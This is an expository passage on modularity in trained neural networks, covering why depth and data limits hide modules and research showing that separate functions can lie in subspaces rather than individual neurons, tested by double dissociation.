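A network can also fail to split into modules because it has too few layers or too little data to represent a division that exists in the task. Patil and colleagues trained networks on a function with five levels, counting the inputs and outputs. Two separate sub-functions fed an intermediate one, which fed two others. Networks with enough layers revealed all of these parts. Shallower networks revealed only the two that used separate inputs, and merged the rest into one module.

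Some apparent failures were valid alternative solutions. Several graphs can represent the same Boolean function, and pruned networks often matched one that needed four or six more connections than the graph Patil and colleagues intended. When each of the final sub-functions fed only one output, some alternatives were as small as the intended graph. In those cases, the function has no single correct set of modules, even though it is fully known.

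The shortage of data is easier to quantify. Qian and colleagues explain why their networks needed exponentially more examples as the number of parts grew. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, a network has to infer that the corresponding derivative is zero. With D inputs, estimating all the derivatives at a point takes at least D nearby examples. Let m be the number of such neighborhoods that fit along one side of the input space. Filling the whole space then requires about

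N ≈ βD × mᴰ

examples, where β is a factor above 1 that allows for curvature and imprecise estimates. With m = 4, and leaving out β, this gives 32 examples for two parts, 1,024 for four and 524,288 for eight.

This rough argument implies that weakly entangled tasks need many more examples than strongly entangled ones. Detecting a weak dependence requires smaller errors in the derivatives, and halving the allowed error roughly quadruples β. With too few examples, a network might miss a real division or cut a weak but real connection, depending on the penalty.

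### Separate functions in the same neurons

Even with enough layers and data, a division may not be visible in individual neurons. One example is the earlier linear network that copies x₁ and x₂ through the hidden neurons h₁ = 0.71(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = 0.71(x₁ − x₂). Switching off h₁ damages both outputs, because each keeps only half of its own input and subtracts half of the other. Neither neuron serves only one output, but removing the combination h₁ + h₂ while keeping h₁ − h₂ sets the first output to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The two functions are therefore separate, but they lie along directions diagonal to the neurons.

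In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) look for such directions in larger networks. They distinguish three levels of modularity. At the unit level, two functions use different neurons. At the orthogonal level, the functions use different subspaces (sets of directions) that a rotation can line up with separate coordinates. At the linear level, the subspaces need not be at right angles, and a more general linear map separates them, with a limit on how much more it can stretch some directions than others.

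Their test is the double dissociation, a standard tool of neuropsychology. Removing one subspace must impair the first function and spare the second, and removing the other must do the reverse. The test therefore requires more than finding information about each function in the network.

Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks from the same family as those in *Growing Brains*, and compared two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. The table gives an index that rises when damage is selective and falls when it affects the wrong task. Softplus is a smooth activation function that never goes below zero, unlike the hyperbolic tangent (tanh).

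| Level of modularity | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, switching off the neurons that seemed most specialized damaged the other task so much that the index was zero. Searching for a better choice of neurons raised it only to 0.08, but the two tasks could be separated once the search could use subspaces. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear index can't be lower than the best orthogonal one. The linear index reported for the softplus network is slightly lower, so the search does not always find the best separation.

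The contrast between the activation functions fits earlier results. Qian and colleagues also found weaker clusters with tanh, and in Dorrell and colleagues' theory, mixing variables can carry a larger penalty when activity cannot fall below zero. A tanh network is therefore under less pressure to give each function its own neurons, but it can still keep the functions apart.

Saha and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained on images. They used pictures of the same scenes in many artistic styles and searched the vision transformer Swin-Base for one subspace that represents content and another that represents style. When each subspace had to consist of whole neurons, a picture's nearest neighbors in the style subspace shared its style 1.1 times as often as its nearest neighbors in the content subspace. The ratio rose to 7.2 when a rotation was allowed and to 16.1 with a general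 linear map. Language models gave similar results for grammar and meaning, but style did not separate well in ResNet image networks.

The evidence from images and language is weaker than that from the recurrent networks, because looking up neighbors shows where information lies but not whether removing it would leave the other function intact. Another concern is that a general linear map can separate two things in many ways, so it could create the structure it appears to find. Saha and colleagues limit how much the map can distort the activity, test it on new data, and report controls that suggest the structure was already there.

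A network without visible modules may therefore still divide its computation. On the independence formula, networks trained without a penalty had a much lower Q than those trained with BIMT. Their wiring was mixed, but they may still have kept the two halves of the formula in separate subspaces. If they did, BIMT moved an existing division onto separate neurons and so made it visible in the wiring. Saha and colleagues note that unit-level modularity permits low wiring costs, because later neurons need to connect only to the neurons that serve their function. A connection cost should therefore favor this kind of modularity over the others.

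Applying the subspace test to the unpenalized networks would show which account is right. The test would have to use the early hidden layers. In the last hidden layer, each output depends on a single direction, so one output's signal can nearly always be removed without disturbing the other, even if the earlier computation is thoroughly mixed.
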